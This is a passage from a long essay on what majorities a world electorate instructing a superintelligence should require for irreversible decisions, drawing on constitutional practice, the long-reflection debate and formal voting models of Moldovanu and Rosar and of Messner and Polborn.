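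Bostrom describes how delay could continue indefinitely even if nobody wants it to be permanent. Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch. If the people who control the timing are always fairly young and healthy, it may suit them to wait a few decades. By then, new people have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about it where a single dominant actor or an international body controls the timing. A world electorate that instructs one superintelligence is close to that case, although its old and sick members have a vote.

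Simple majority reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since 51% could still deny the treatment to the other 49%. For a treatment that people take individually, it may be better to ask whether anyone else should have a vote. Decisions about an asteroid or a shade in orbit can't be left to each person in this way.

### What waiting preserves

Defenders of the graduated rule can reply that waiting usually keeps more options open. The world can still adopt the treatment after refusing it for ten years, but ten years of use may change the world too much to go back. Moldovanu and Rosar also find in their model that setting the threshold too low can do much more harm than setting it too high.

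The reply holds for humanity as a whole, which still has both options in year ten, but not for the people who died in the meantime. Anyone who relies on it is treating the electorate as one continuing decision-maker, and has to admit that keeping the electorate's options open deprives some members of theirs. The reply also needs the word "usually", because some proposals, like deflecting an asteroid, have a deadline.

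Waiting is also worth more if people learn from it, but sometimes they can learn about a reform only by trying it. According to Moldovanu and Rosar's summary, a 1991 paper by the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik found that this can lead majorities to reject reforms they would later have supported. In an invented example, a hundred people vote on a reform, and 40 know that they will each gain £10. Of the other 60, 15 will gain £10 each and 45 will lose £5 each, but nobody knows who will gain and who will lose. Each of the 60 therefore expects to lose £1.25 on average and votes No, so the reform fails by 60 to 40. Had it gone ahead, 55 people would have gained and voted to keep it.

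A bad reform can get through in the same way. Suppose 40 people know that they will lose £10 each. Of the other 60, 45 will gain £5 each and 15 will lose £10 each, but nobody knows who will be in which group. The 60 expect a small gain and vote Yes, and 55 people end up worse off. If the reform is reversible, they repeal it. The good reform that failed stays rejected, because nobody finds out that it was good. Simple majority therefore already favours the status quo in this setting, and a supermajority would add to the bias.

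As Moldovanu and Rosar point out, the main cause of this bias disappears if the reform is irreversible. In the invented example, voters would still reject the good reform, but they could no longer undo the bad one. If people can also learn something without adopting the reform, waiting has an option value, and in their model simple majority errs towards change. So Fernandez and Rodrik's finding is a good argument against supermajorities for reversible reforms, but a weak one for simple majority on permanent questions. In the ageing case, people could learn a lot about the treatment's medical effects from a trial with volunteers, without a worldwide decision, but much less about what happens to a society where hardly anyone grows old.

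### Classifying the refusal as well

A defender of the graduated rule could instead apply the same test to refusing an action as to taking it, as in the asteroid case. The treatment would be hard to reverse, but refusing it for ten years would be irreversible, so refusing would need the larger majority.

This deals with the unfairness, but it gives up the idea that the status quo is a safe default. It can also leave a question undecided. If approval needs 67% and refusal needs 90%, a vote of 60% in favour and 40% against meets neither threshold, but the treatment must either go ahead or not. The rule therefore needs a further provision for such cases, and that provision will decide most of the difficult ones.

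The result also depends on how long a refusal lasts. If people vote on the treatment every year, each No delays it by only a year, and the classifier may reasonably treat that No as reversible because the option will still be there next time. But if the treatment would have prevented half of all deaths, each year of delay leads to about 31 million preventable deaths, and ten such votes produce the whole 310 million. This is splitting in reverse, since voters reach a permanent result through a series of refusals that each look temporary. However, a strict classifier would treat almost every refusal as irreversible for someone. Rejecting a safer road junction for a year may lead to one death, and if that were enough to make the refusal irreversible, the test would no longer distinguish between proposals.

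### When both choices are permanent

If neither a Yes nor a No can be undone, irreversibility is no reason to treat them differently. A defender of the graduated rule can accept this and use a simple majority in such cases. That would solve the problem with the asteroid vote, but the rule would no longer require wide agreement for some of the most serious decisions a superintelligence could put to people.

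Refusing the treatment for ten years would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. Approving one that slowly made everybody infertile could end humanity. Both outcomes are irreversible, but few people would consider them equally bad. Anyone who wants a higher threshold for the second danger therefore has to argue from its size and probability, not its permanence.

A rule could instead require a large majority for either choice. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, point out that complaints about a conservative bias apply only to rules that set a high threshold for one side. A symmetrical rule avoids the bias but often produces no verdict. It violates May's condition of positive responsiveness, because after a 50–50 split one extra vote for either side changes nothing. An assembly that reaches no verdict can sometimes keep talking, but a deferring superintelligence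 that gets no verdict on the treatment does nothing, so people go on dying as they would have if the electorate had voted No.

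## The case for postponing permanent decisions or spreading them over time

An electorate could tell the superintelligence to wait instead of deciding about the probes this year. People who favour waiting may mean different things. Some would rule out certain permanent actions for good. Others would forbid them until the world meets some condition, such as a scientific consensus. Others would allow them once agreement has lasted, for example through two votes several years apart. People probably confuse these positions because they all keep the probes on the ground for now, but they differ on whether and when a launch could be allowed.

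### Bans that nobody can lift

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, permanently bans some amendments. Parliament can change most of the text with a two-thirds majority in each of its two chambers, but Article 79(3) forbids even a unanimous parliament from removing certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states.

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does not list itself among the provisions it protects. A parliament might therefore try to split the abolition of democracy into two steps, repealing the article with one two-thirds vote and abolishing democracy with the next. Most German constitutional lawyers think the article rules this out, but they have to infer that from its purpose. A superintelligence that enforced such a ban would need to know in advance whether the ban itself could be repealed.

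Germany could probably reverse even a permanent ban. Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when the German people freely adopt a new constitution, and in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether the limits in Article 79(3) would bind them in doing so. The judges and police who enforce the ban can also change their minds or lose power. A ban enforced by AI systems could last as long as the locked-in values that Forethought describes. If a superintelligence refused every later instruction to lift a ban, the ban would be irreversible for everyone, and under the schedule in the first section, adopting it would require a unanimous electorate. The Basic Law would have failed that test, because its drafting assembly approved it by 53 votes to 12, or about 82%.

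A graduated rule therefore makes a permanent ban on launching the probes as hard to adopt as a decision to launch them. Supporters of permanent bans can answer that some bans keep choices open. Article 79(3), for example, stops today's majority from taking the vote away from later majorities. But a permanent ban on leaving the solar system mostly removes a choice, and a ban that a later vote could lift would keep the probes on the ground just as well in the meantime. Unamendable clauses seem best suited to protecting the voting itself. Even then, the drafters have to get them right the first time, and Yudkowsky doubted he could.

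### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill make the most ambitious proposal for waiting until the world meets a condition. *What is existential security?* quotes Ord's three-phase strategy for humanity from his book *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity first reaches existential security, where its long-term potential is safe from catastrophe. It then goes through what Ord calls the Long Reflection, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage in which Ord wants people to take their time deciding which future they "truly desire".

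*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill explains why he wants a long period of reflection. Aristotle defended slavery even though he was brilliant and morally serious, so MacAskill thinks people today are probably making moral errors just as serious. He would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. He then imagines ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years before anyone settles other stars. If civilization lasts a billion years, that is the same share of its life as seven hours in an 80-year human life. AI systems would supply arguments, but people would make the judgments, at least at first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell the systems to work out what is right and then do it.

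He hopes that people's values will converge, and suggests that if they don't, different parts of the universe could serve different values. But someone has to judge when people have converged enough, or whether a compromise is acceptable. If 78% favour a plan after 10,000 years, the electorate must still decide whether to proceed without the other 22%, as it would today, although it should know much more about the plan.

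The value of waiting also depends on who will be in charge later. Lukas Gloor, quoted by MichaelA, argues that people overrate the option value of leaving moral questions to future generations. If careful and open-minded people end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. The greater danger is that events get out of hand and such people never get to decide. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, worries instead that people would not use the time well. Few people think hard about how to do the most good even now, and many might ignore the right answer if an AI system told them. Bentham's Bulldog would hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that keep revising their values, once they have passed tests of their motives, philosophical ability and judgment in less important matters. This proposal also involves waiting until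 a condition is met, but people would then give up most of the decisions that Ord and MacAskill want them to prepare for.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that developers who become able to steer the future should first end the period in which somebody could destroy the world with AI, and make no lasting decisions until it is over. Then, with no deadline, they should pass those decisions to a process that allows for moral progress, without locking in their own values or anyone else's. He does not think an immediate, binding vote of all humanity on every aspect of the future would work.

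A rule that postponed all permanent actions could block the action that makes it safe to postpone the others. To end the danger from AI, someone may have to stop everybody else from building dangerous AI, and Soares expects that a small group will have to act. That step could be very hard to undo, so the rule might delay it too.

### Who would enforce the wait

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson objects to what a long pause would require. He argues, as the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* sets out at length, that small choices by many different people add up within a few decades to changes that society could reverse only at enormous cost. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require controlling almost everything, whereas preventing a nuclear war requires controlling only a few dangerous things. Hanson thinks that any system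 able to do this would deserve the name "world government".

He also expects people to get used to a static world and start seeing it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the pause might become a permanent ban that nobody had voted for.

One participant in the same discussion replies that a long reflection could allow changes that would take enormous resources to reverse, and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another answers that if people may use enough resources, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible. How oppressive the pause would be therefore depends largely on how much time and how many resources a reversal may take. If the pause banned everything that people could not undo within five years, the authorities would have to police where people build cities and how many children they have.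 With a limit of fifty years, they could police much less.

It may be better to ban a short list of actions. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, perhaps with an exception for verifiably scientific missions. It also suggests restrictions that begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Someone would still have to watch for launches, but not for every change in society. Accelerating even a one-kilogram probe to 99% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as exploding 130 million tonnes of TNT releases, so a launch ought to be hard to hide.

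A deferring superintelligence makes part of the enforcement easy, but the electorate would also have to stop anyone from building a second superintelligence that doesn't wait. That brings back some of Hanson's worry. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly argues that the long reflection sounds liberal in the abstract but risks becoming illiberal in practice. It favors adapting existing liberal institutions over inventing new ones.

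### A condition without a number

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit headed by the physicist Max Tegmark, published the Statement on Superintelligence. *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (The World, 2025) reports that the signatories included Nobel laureates and celebrities. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in" (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

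The Statement names no threshold for either condition. It doesn't say which scientists count, or whether "public" means the people of one country or of the world. Its organizers seem to have come closest to measuring buy-in with a poll. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% agreed with their position and 5% supported the status quo. But the poll measured support for the ban, not the buy-in for development that lifting it would require. The organizers also don't appear to have explained how anyone would measure scientific consensus.

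The missing details could decide the result. Suppose a future poll finds 55% in favour of lifting the ban, 30% against and 15% unsure. That is 55% of the public but almost 65% of those with an opinion. Both figures are majorities and neither reaches two thirds, but only the second would pass a 60% threshold.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, summarizes its aim as delaying development until it can be done safely. The summary does not mention public support, so solving the technical problem might meet this condition but not the Statement's if people still didn't want superintelligence. *The Long (Self-)Correction* asks of such pauses, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" It answers that humans aren't safe as builders or overseers of powerful AI, which better engineering alone would not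 change.

Vague wording probably helped the Statement attract signatures, since people who would want 60% support and people who would want 90% could both sign it. The same wording is less useful as an instruction, because a ban that came into force with it would become the status quo, and officials would have to choose the numbers later, when everybody knew who would gain from a high or low threshold.

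### Agreements that waiting would prevent

Waiting for more information can also destroy an opportunity. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China each have a 50% chance of using advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage. Each controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, the winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of its final resources, it values this gamble only as much as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each 5,000.

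Both countries should therefore want to sign early. Once one country believes its chance of winning is above about 92%, it prefers the gamble to an even split. A rule that forbids lasting agreements until people know more would prevent this agreement. The essay does suggest safeguards against a rash deal, including a cap on how much of their future resources people can commit and a clause that cancels a deal if a later AI model judges that the parties reasoned badly when they made it. But neither country could be sure its rival would keep to the agreement after pulling ahead.

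### Voting twice

To test whether agreement lasts, Sweden requires its parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, in identical form, with a general election in between. A simple majority is enough each time. Normally, the proposal must also be submitted to the chamber at least nine months before the election. A third of the members can force a referendum on election day, in which voters can reject the amendment before the second vote.

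The whole process can still be fairly quick. In November 2022, two months after the election, Sweden's parliament gave its second approval to an amendment allowing tighter limits on freedom of association for groups involved in terrorism, and the amendment took effect in January. The Swedish rule tests whether agreement survives an election, which is much less than surviving a generation. The test is also indirect, because people vote for a party for many reasons and few may be thinking about the constitution. A world electorate could vote on the proposal itself both times, as in Moldovanu and Rosar's mechanism of two consecutive wins.

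Suppose a solar storm wrecks power grids on three continents, and a month later 91% of voters want to launch the probes so that civilization has a backup. A year later, support has fallen to 44%. A 90% threshold would have allowed the launch, but requiring a second vote a year later would have prevented it. Now suppose a different proposal gets 57%, 58% and 56% in three votes held six years apart. It falls well short of two thirds each time, although its support clearly doesn't depend on a temporary scare.

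A high threshold ensures only that many people agree on one day. It does little to prevent a mistake that most people make together, such as believing a false report, because that can produce a very large majority. Condorcet's argument about juries has the same limit, since jurors' votes are strong evidence only if they judge independently. If a second vote comes after the report has been exposed as false, people can correct the mistake. A long gap between votes also brings in new voters. After twenty years, roughly a third of the world's adults would have been too young to vote the first time.

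Repeated votes protect a lasting minority much less than a high threshold does. In the second example, the same 43% may lose every time, whereas a 90% threshold would let them block the proposal. But each extra vote gives opponents another chance to defeat a proposal. If a proposal has an 80% chance of winning each vote, and the results are independent, it has only a 51% chance of winning three in a row.

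### Decisions that expire

People can also act for a limited period and then vote on whether to continue, rather than voting several times before acting. In a 2025 proposal for Forethought, MacAskill suggested that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, perhaps twenty years, unless people reauthorize them. The period could also depend on how much computation has taken place, since AI might fit a century of change into a few years. MacAskill thinks this approach especially suits questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights to give AI systems and who may use resources in space.

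He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Other countries found it easier to join the United States in the project because the first agreements were temporary.

The 2026 essay on early agreements also considers time limits. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But a known end date can weaken an agreement. Forethought warns that the parties may race for a better bargaining position as the date approaches, and that the agreement could collapse before it expires. If one side has become much stronger by then, the new terms will favor it.

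If a policy has an expiry date, its supporters have to win another vote to keep it. This works for treaties and licences but not for most physical actions. If permission to launch probes expires after twenty years, the launches stop, but the probes already on their way keep going. Expiry dates are also risky for bans, because if a vote to renew a ban on probes narrowly fails, somebody could launch one the next morning. The end of the ban should probably trigger a separate vote on launching, with no launches until it passes.

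### Deadlines and changed voters

Repeated votes are a poor way to handle an emergency. If an asteroid will hit in ten years and the rule requires two votes six years apart, only four years are left to deflect it, and a later push has to be larger. Even without a deadline, people can die while they wait, as with the ageing treatment. Sweden allows a parliamentary committee to shorten the nine-month period if at least five sixths of its members agree. A world electorate could use the same threshold to declare an emergency, but it would still need to trust the superintelligence's estimate of how much time was left, and just over a sixth of voters could insist on waiting.

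The first decision may also change the people who vote in the second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes technology that would let people reshape their own preferences or their children's. Suppose voters approve such a technology for twenty years, and it makes users more trusting. If 95% then vote to renew it, the result is weak evidence that the original decision was wise.

The Swedish procedure mostly avoids this problem because the amendment isn't in force between the two votes, but voters learn less about how it would work. A decision that expires lets them experience its effects, though that experience may change what they want. Doing nothing may also change what people want. According to Hanson, a long pause would teach them to dislike change.

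In a letter to James Madison that Forethought quotes, Thomas Jefferson argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. He chose 19 years because he estimated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead by then. If voters approved the ageing treatment for 19 years and it worked, most of them would still be alive for the renewal vote. They could change their minds, but far fewer of them than Jefferson expected would have been replaced by a new generation.

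## What voting models say about irreversible choices

People who expect a question to come back may vote differently from people who think today's vote will settle it. Several economists have modelled this and calculated how much agreement a permanent choice should need. One model, which Moldovanu and Rosar wrote with Britain's exit from the European Union in mind, has a very large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to stay or leave for good.

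### A vote that comes round every period

In each period, staying gives everyone ½, while leaving gives 1 to that period's winners and 0 to the losers. The share of winners, p, changes at random each period. People know whether they would win this period, but current winners are no more likely than anyone else to win in the next. After the electorate leaves, everyone gets 1 or 0 in every later period.

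The discount factor, d, measures how much people care about the future. If d is 0.9, a payoff in the next period is worth 90% of the same payoff now.

A planner who counts everyone equally would leave only when p is at least p* = ½ + D, where

D = d × E[max(0, D + ½ − p)]

and E stands for the average over all the values p might take. D is the option value of staying. Leaving now changes the average payoff in this period by p − ½, but society then loses the chance to choose again. That chance matters in the next period only if p turns out to be below p*, because society would then want to stay. It is worth p* − p in that case and nothing otherwise. Its average value, discounted by d, is D.

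The equation has a simple solution if every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average of max(0, p* − p) is then p*²/2, so p* − ½ = d × p*²/2, and solving for p* gives

p* = (1 − √(1 − d))/d.

The percentages below come from this formula. They are a worked example, not results that Moldovanu and Rosar report.

| Discount factor d | Share of winners needed to leave |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% |
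| 0.8 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 91% |

The same percentages are the best thresholds for a vote. At d = 0.9, each voter has ½ at stake in the current period, while D is only 0.26. Winners therefore vote to leave and losers vote to stay, and the option value changes nobody's vote. Under simple majority, the electorate leaves as soon as 51% of people gain, but it should wait until 76% do, which a 76% threshold ensures.

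### What else moves the threshold

In this model, a period is the time people take to change sides, so the threshold depends on how quickly they do so. The next table uses the same formula with two interest rates.

| Time until people change sides | Interest rate of 1% a year | Interest rate of 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 91% | 85% |
| Ten years | 76% | 66% |
| Twenty-five years | 68% | 58% |

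If opinions change slowly, the best threshold is lower, because people would have to wait a long time for a different answer. Moldovanu and Rosar point out that if the same people win and lose in every period, simple majority is best, since waiting would not change the answer.

The threshold also depends on how good the action is likely to look later. Suppose d is 0.9 and the share of winners is always equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 100%. The best threshold is then only 51%. If the range is instead 0% to 60%, the electorate should never leave. The action is equally permanent in both cases, so a graduated rule based only on permanence will set the wrong threshold for at least one of them. The ageing treatment probably resembles the first case, since most people who would benefit from it today would also benefit in ten years.

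Moldovanu and Rosar also assume that everybody either gains a lot or loses a lot. When they add voters with milder views, the result can change. In one of their examples, simple majority is best when only 20% of voters have extreme stakes and most of the others are close to indifferent. Once at least half of voters have extreme stakes, a supermajority is best again.

### A hasty exit that nobody wants

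Simple majority can also go wrong when even the people who currently gain from leaving would rather stay forever. Suppose that either 60% or 10% of people gain from leaving in each period, with equal chances, and that d is 0.9. Staying forever is worth 5 to everyone. A current winner who leaves gets 1 now and an average of 0.35 in each later period, which is worth only 4.15 in total.

But a winner may expect others to vote for whatever benefits them now. A vote to stay today then does not keep the electorate in for long, because there is an even chance that 60% will want to leave next time. Staying is worth only 3.98 to her under that expectation, so she votes to leave. If all the winners reason like this, the electorate leaves by 60% to 40%, and their expectation comes true. If they had all expected one another to vote to stay, they would have stayed and been better off.

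Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no voter would want to vote differently given how the others vote. Moldovanu and Rosar prove that both can exist under simple majority even when all voters agree that it would be best never to leave. In the 2019 working paper version, they suggest that campaigners could encourage the bad equilibrium by promising to try again until they win. Similarly, a voter who would prefer that nobody ever launched the probes might still vote for a launch that brings work to her region if she thinks a later electorate will launch them anyway.

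A high enough threshold prevents a hasty exit. In the example above, two thirds is enough because winners never exceed 60%. A higher threshold also makes people wait longer for an exit, so a winner has less reason to think it will happen soon whatever she does. In one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, where people gain from leaving 43% of the time on average and d is 0.9, their formula gives a necessary threshold of about 79%. Simple majority would allow a hasty exit in that example however much people cared about the future.

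### Thresholds that are too low or too high

A hasty exit does more harm the more people care about the future. In the example with 60% and 10%, it lowers the average payoff by about 1.1 when d is 0.9, by 15 when d is 0.99 and by 150 when d is 0.999. For comparison, the gap between a winner's and a loser's payoff in a single period is 1. Moldovanu and Rosar prove that in some environments this loss has no upper limit as d approaches 1.

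In this model, setting the threshold too high does much less damage when leaving usually benefits most people. Suppose the threshold is 95%. People who would lose by leaving today expect to gain from leaving in most later periods, so a long delay hurts them too. Once they expect the delay to hurt them more than one bad period would, some of them start voting to leave. As d approaches 1, the loss from setting the threshold too high stays below 1.

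This is a good argument for preferring a threshold that is too high to one that is too low, but only if losers expect to become winners. Voters who firmly believe that death is good for us would not come to support the ageing treatment after a few years of delay. Moldovanu and Rosar find that when voters' interests persist to some extent, losers become more eager to stay, which weakens the effect that limits the damage. Winners also become more eager to leave. This makes a hasty exit more likely, so they think persistence strengthens the case for a supermajority. Their argument holds the best policy fixed, and it does not help with a good proposal that a third of voters will always oppose.

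The model also holds the value of the status quo constant. If the status quo gets worse each year, as it does for people who are growing old or living with a warming climate, waiting is more harmful than it is in the model.

### Letting either side win for good

Before the 2016 Brexit referendum, Nigel Farage, leader of the UK Independence Party, said a 52–48 defeat would be "unfinished business" but a two-to-one loss would end the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar turn this idea into a voting rule. If either side reaches a set supermajority, its victory is permanent. Otherwise, the electorate votes again in the next period.

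Suppose the threshold for both sides is 60% in the earlier example. In a period when only 10% of people gain from leaving, the other 90% can make staying permanent. Both groups will want this if they fear a hasty exit later. A winner who votes to stay today therefore has an even chance of a permanent stay, which raises the value of staying from 3.98 to 4.44. Leaving would give her only 4.15, so she votes to stay and the hasty exit never starts. Moldovanu and Rosar prove that this works for any threshold above one half, provided people care enough about the future, so getting the threshold exactly right becomes less important.

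The rule requires a way to make a refusal permanent, which parliaments usually lack. A deferring superintelligence could make a refusal permanent by never holding another vote on the probes. But the schedule requires unanimity for a permanent ban, and here 60% of voters could impose one.

Permanently deciding to stay is harmless if leaving is never a good idea. If leaving sometimes is, the electorate has to avoid closing the question too early. In the model, when only 10% of people gain from leaving, four ninths of the losers vote to leave against their immediate interest, which produces an exact tie and keeps the question open. It is hard to imagine billions of people doing this. If the losers voted for what suits them now, they would win by 90% to 10% and nobody could ever leave. Two-sided voting therefore seems safest for proposals that people are already fairly sure they should never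 accept.

### Two votes in a row

In the working paper, Moldovanu and Rosar also examine a rule under which leaving must win in two consecutive periods. They cite Rogoff's suggestion that Britain should have held two popular votes at least two years apart, followed by a 60% vote in the House of Commons.

After a vote to stay, the next vote can only allow a second vote on leaving. Nobody gains or loses immediately from the first of these votes, so today's winners and losers have the same interests. If they expect the second vote to lead to a bad exit, they all vote No in the first. This prevents a hasty exit whenever it is best never to leave, even if both votes need only a simple majority.

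If leaving is sometimes a good idea, requiring a second vote can cause a harmful delay. An electorate that narrowly votes to stay must then vote to leave twice before it can leave, even if 90% of voters would gain from leaving in the next period. Where leaving usually helps and people do not care too much about the future, two simple majorities work better than two supermajorities. A higher threshold makes the second vote more likely to fail, and the electorate then has to start again.

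These results depend on voters thinking ahead in the first vote. In practice, some might use it to protest against the government because a win would have no immediate effect. They would have to think more carefully before the second vote, but by then the proposal would already have won a majority and might be difficult to stop.

### When people can sometimes go back

Moldovanu and Rosar treat leaving as permanent. Their equation is easy to extend to actions that people can sometimes undo, though their paper does not do so. Suppose that, after the electorate leaves, the choice reopens with probability r at the start of each later period, and that going back costs nothing. If the choice reopens, people who left are in the same position as people who stayed. Keeping the choice open is therefore an advantage only if it would not have reopened after leaving, which has probability 1 − r, so d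 in the equation becomes d(1 − r).

At d = 0.9, with every value of p still equally likely, the best threshold falls as reopening becomes more likely.

| Chance that the choice reopens in each period | Best threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 57% |
| 1 | 50% |

This is a graduated rule, and it follows from option value alone. It also suggests that the threshold should fall smoothly, without the schedule's large jumps between classes. A 10% chance of reopening the decision in each period already lowers the threshold by six points.

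The calculation assumes that an action must meet the threshold again each time the choice reopens. In the second row, an action that passes with 72% of the vote has to stop if only 65% vote to keep it when the choice reopens. Most laws instead stay in force until there are enough votes to repeal them, and another model shows how much this difference matters.

### Projects with different costs

*The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) drops the assumption that winners gain as much as losers lose. In its main model, a group votes on a project that costs each person c per period and pays winners 1 and losers nothing. A winner gains 1 − c and a loser loses c, so the project is better when c is lower. Everyone has an even chance of winning in each of two periods. Before the first vote, people know whether they will win in the first period,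 but not whether they will win in the second.

If the project passes in the first period, it lasts for both periods. If it fails, the group votes again at the start of the second. The same threshold applies to both votes and to every project, because Messner and Polborn think people would have trouble verifying c. When the group chooses its threshold, it considers all values of c between 0 and 1 equally likely.

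Simple majority is the best rule when there is no second vote. A second vote raises the best threshold to between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds, apart from rounding in small groups. Simple majority then does worse than every other rule, including unanimity.

Messner and Polborn (2008), in *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions*, give a simple explanation for large electorates. Without a second vote, today's losers support any project with c up to 1/4, because they have an even chance of gaining from it later. Today's winners support any project with c up to 3/4. If there is a second vote under simple majority, any project that fails today has an even chance of passing tomorrow. Because losers can wait for that vote, they support only projects with c up to 1/6 today, and some good projects fail.

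Winners become less careful. If c is 0.8 and the project passes now, a winner gains 0.2 in the first period but expects to lose 0.3 in the second, for an expected loss of 0.1 overall. If she votes No, the project may still pass next time, when she is as likely to lose as to win, and her expected loss is 0.15. She therefore votes Yes, even though she would prefer that the project never pass. This resembles the hasty exit, and every voter would gain from switching to unanimity before the vote.

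A supermajority rule solves both problems. In a large electorate, almost exactly half of the voters will be winners in the second period, so a project that needs 60% cannot pass on their votes alone. People know this and vote in the first period as if the decision were final. Only projects with c up to 1/4 pass, and everyone supports them. Over both periods, the average gain per person is 0.19, compared with 0.10 under simple majority.

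### When the option to wait does harm

The option to postpone a decision never leaves a single investor worse off, because she can ignore it. But a voter in a group has to account for the chance that others will use it. Messner and Polborn prove that a group of more than five voters does better with a single final vote than with the option to wait, even when it uses the best voting threshold for each procedure. This is a concern for proposals to postpone permanent decisions, because announcing a later vote can make the first one go worse.

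As the number of voters grows, the harm from waiting shrinks towards zero, provided the threshold is above one half. The differences between supermajority thresholds also shrink, so a 60% threshold would do about as well as a 90% one among billions of independent voters. The range from 7/11 to two thirds is therefore most useful for committees and offers very little guidance on what a world electorate should require.

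But a pandemic or a war can move most people's views in the same direction, so billions of people do not change their minds independently. In the 2008 version, Messner and Polborn let everybody's chance of gaining in the second period depend on the same random event. With nine voters, the best threshold is still two thirds, but with 99 or 199 it rises to about 80%. The best threshold falls if each person's interests stay much the same over time, and it returns to a simple majority if those interests never change. Moldovanu and Rosar's model also gives a simple majority in that last case.

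The 2012 article also allows the two votes to have different thresholds. In a large group, the best combination is close to a simple majority in the first vote and at least 7/11 in the second. With the right pair of thresholds, the option to wait no longer does harm. A high threshold in the second vote discourages people from rejecting a good project in the hope of a better moment, and it reassures those who fear that a bad one will come back. This suggests that a proposal should face a higher threshold when it returns after being rejected. However, Messner and Polborn doubt that anyone could objectively tell a new project from an old one presented as new.

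### Why easier undoing did not lower the threshold

Messner and Polborn find that letting people undo a project does not lower the best threshold. In their model, the group can end a project before the second period. With some probability, ending it causes no loss, and otherwise the loss would be too large for anyone to want to end it. With 51 voters, the best threshold is 34 votes, or two thirds, when nobody can undo a project, and it rises to 36 or 37 as undoing it without loss becomes more likely.

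Suppose a large electorate needs a 60% vote to adopt a project and the same 60% to end it, and ending it is always free. In the second period, about half of the voters want to end the project, so it continues. The project is almost permanent even though the rules allow voters to end it, and people take this into account when they first vote.

In this model, that is useful because projects differ in how much winners gain and losers lose. If a simple majority can start or stop a project in any period, winners vote Yes and losers vote No whatever c is. Bad projects then run as often as good ones, and the average gain is close to zero. But when people expect a project to last, they have to consider how it will affect them if they later become losers. A project whose losses exceed its gains then has trouble getting wide support.

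The result is much weaker if a different majority can undo the project. The next table uses the assumptions of the large-electorate case, except that undoing the project is free. "Supermajority" means any threshold clearly above one half. Messner and Polborn discuss the first two rows, and the other three extend their model.

| Vote needed to adopt | What happens to the project in the second period | Average gain per person |
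|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | A simple majority can end it | About 0 |
| Supermajority | A supermajority can end it | 0.19 |
| Supermajority | A simple majority can end it | 0.10 |
| Simple majority | A supermajority can end it | 0.10 |
| Supermajority | It ends unless a supermajority renews it | About 0 |

Almost nothing passes in the last row. People know the project will probably lapse, so losers have no reason to accept it now for later gains, and winners alone cannot reach the threshold. The high threshold works in the second row because the decision there is hard to change.

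The model shows that wide agreement is useful when an action will stay in place unless an equally large majority removes it, and when the number of people who gain is a poor guide to how much people gain or lose. It does not show that reversible actions need wide agreement in general.

### Choosing the majority that can reverse a decision

Moldovanu and Rosar's equation can also show how much the vote to undo matters when winners and losers have equal stakes. Suppose again that d is 0.9, that every value of p is equally likely, and that people can undo the action for free in any later period if enough of them want to. This is another extension of their model.

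| Share of votes needed to undo the action | Best threshold for adopting it |
|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 50% |
| Two thirds | 51% |
| 75% | 54% |
| 90% | 62% |
| Unanimity | 76% |

If undoing an action requires a unanimous vote, the best threshold for adopting it is 76%, the same as for an action that can never be undone. This is true even if operators could physically reverse the action in an afternoon, because one voter can block the reversal.

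The tests in the schedule cover only the time and cost of undoing an action. They should also cover the size of the vote needed to undo it. An action that takes a 90% vote to stop should not count as reversible just because the machinery has an off switch.

A graduated rule also needs a default for when no later vote reaches its threshold. The action might continue until enough people vote to end it, or end unless enough people vote to renew it. With a threshold of two thirds and 55% support for the action, it would continue under the first default and stop under the second. The rule must also set when the later vote takes place, because a right to undo an action is of little use if the action's supporters can choose when to hold the vote.

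If an action needs only a simple majority because it is reversible, it seems right to let a simple majority end it too. In Messner and Polborn's model, however, voters who are losing from a good project at the time may stop it before its benefits arrive. A minimum term of a few years would reduce that problem, provided people could still easily undo the action when the term ended.

Suppose the shade in orbit is approved with 55% of the vote, which is enough because its operators can fold it away within five years. Nobody has specified what vote is needed to fold it, and officials later decide on two thirds. The shade would then stay up even if 66% of voters wanted it gone.

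## What constitutional amendment rules and death-penalty juries show

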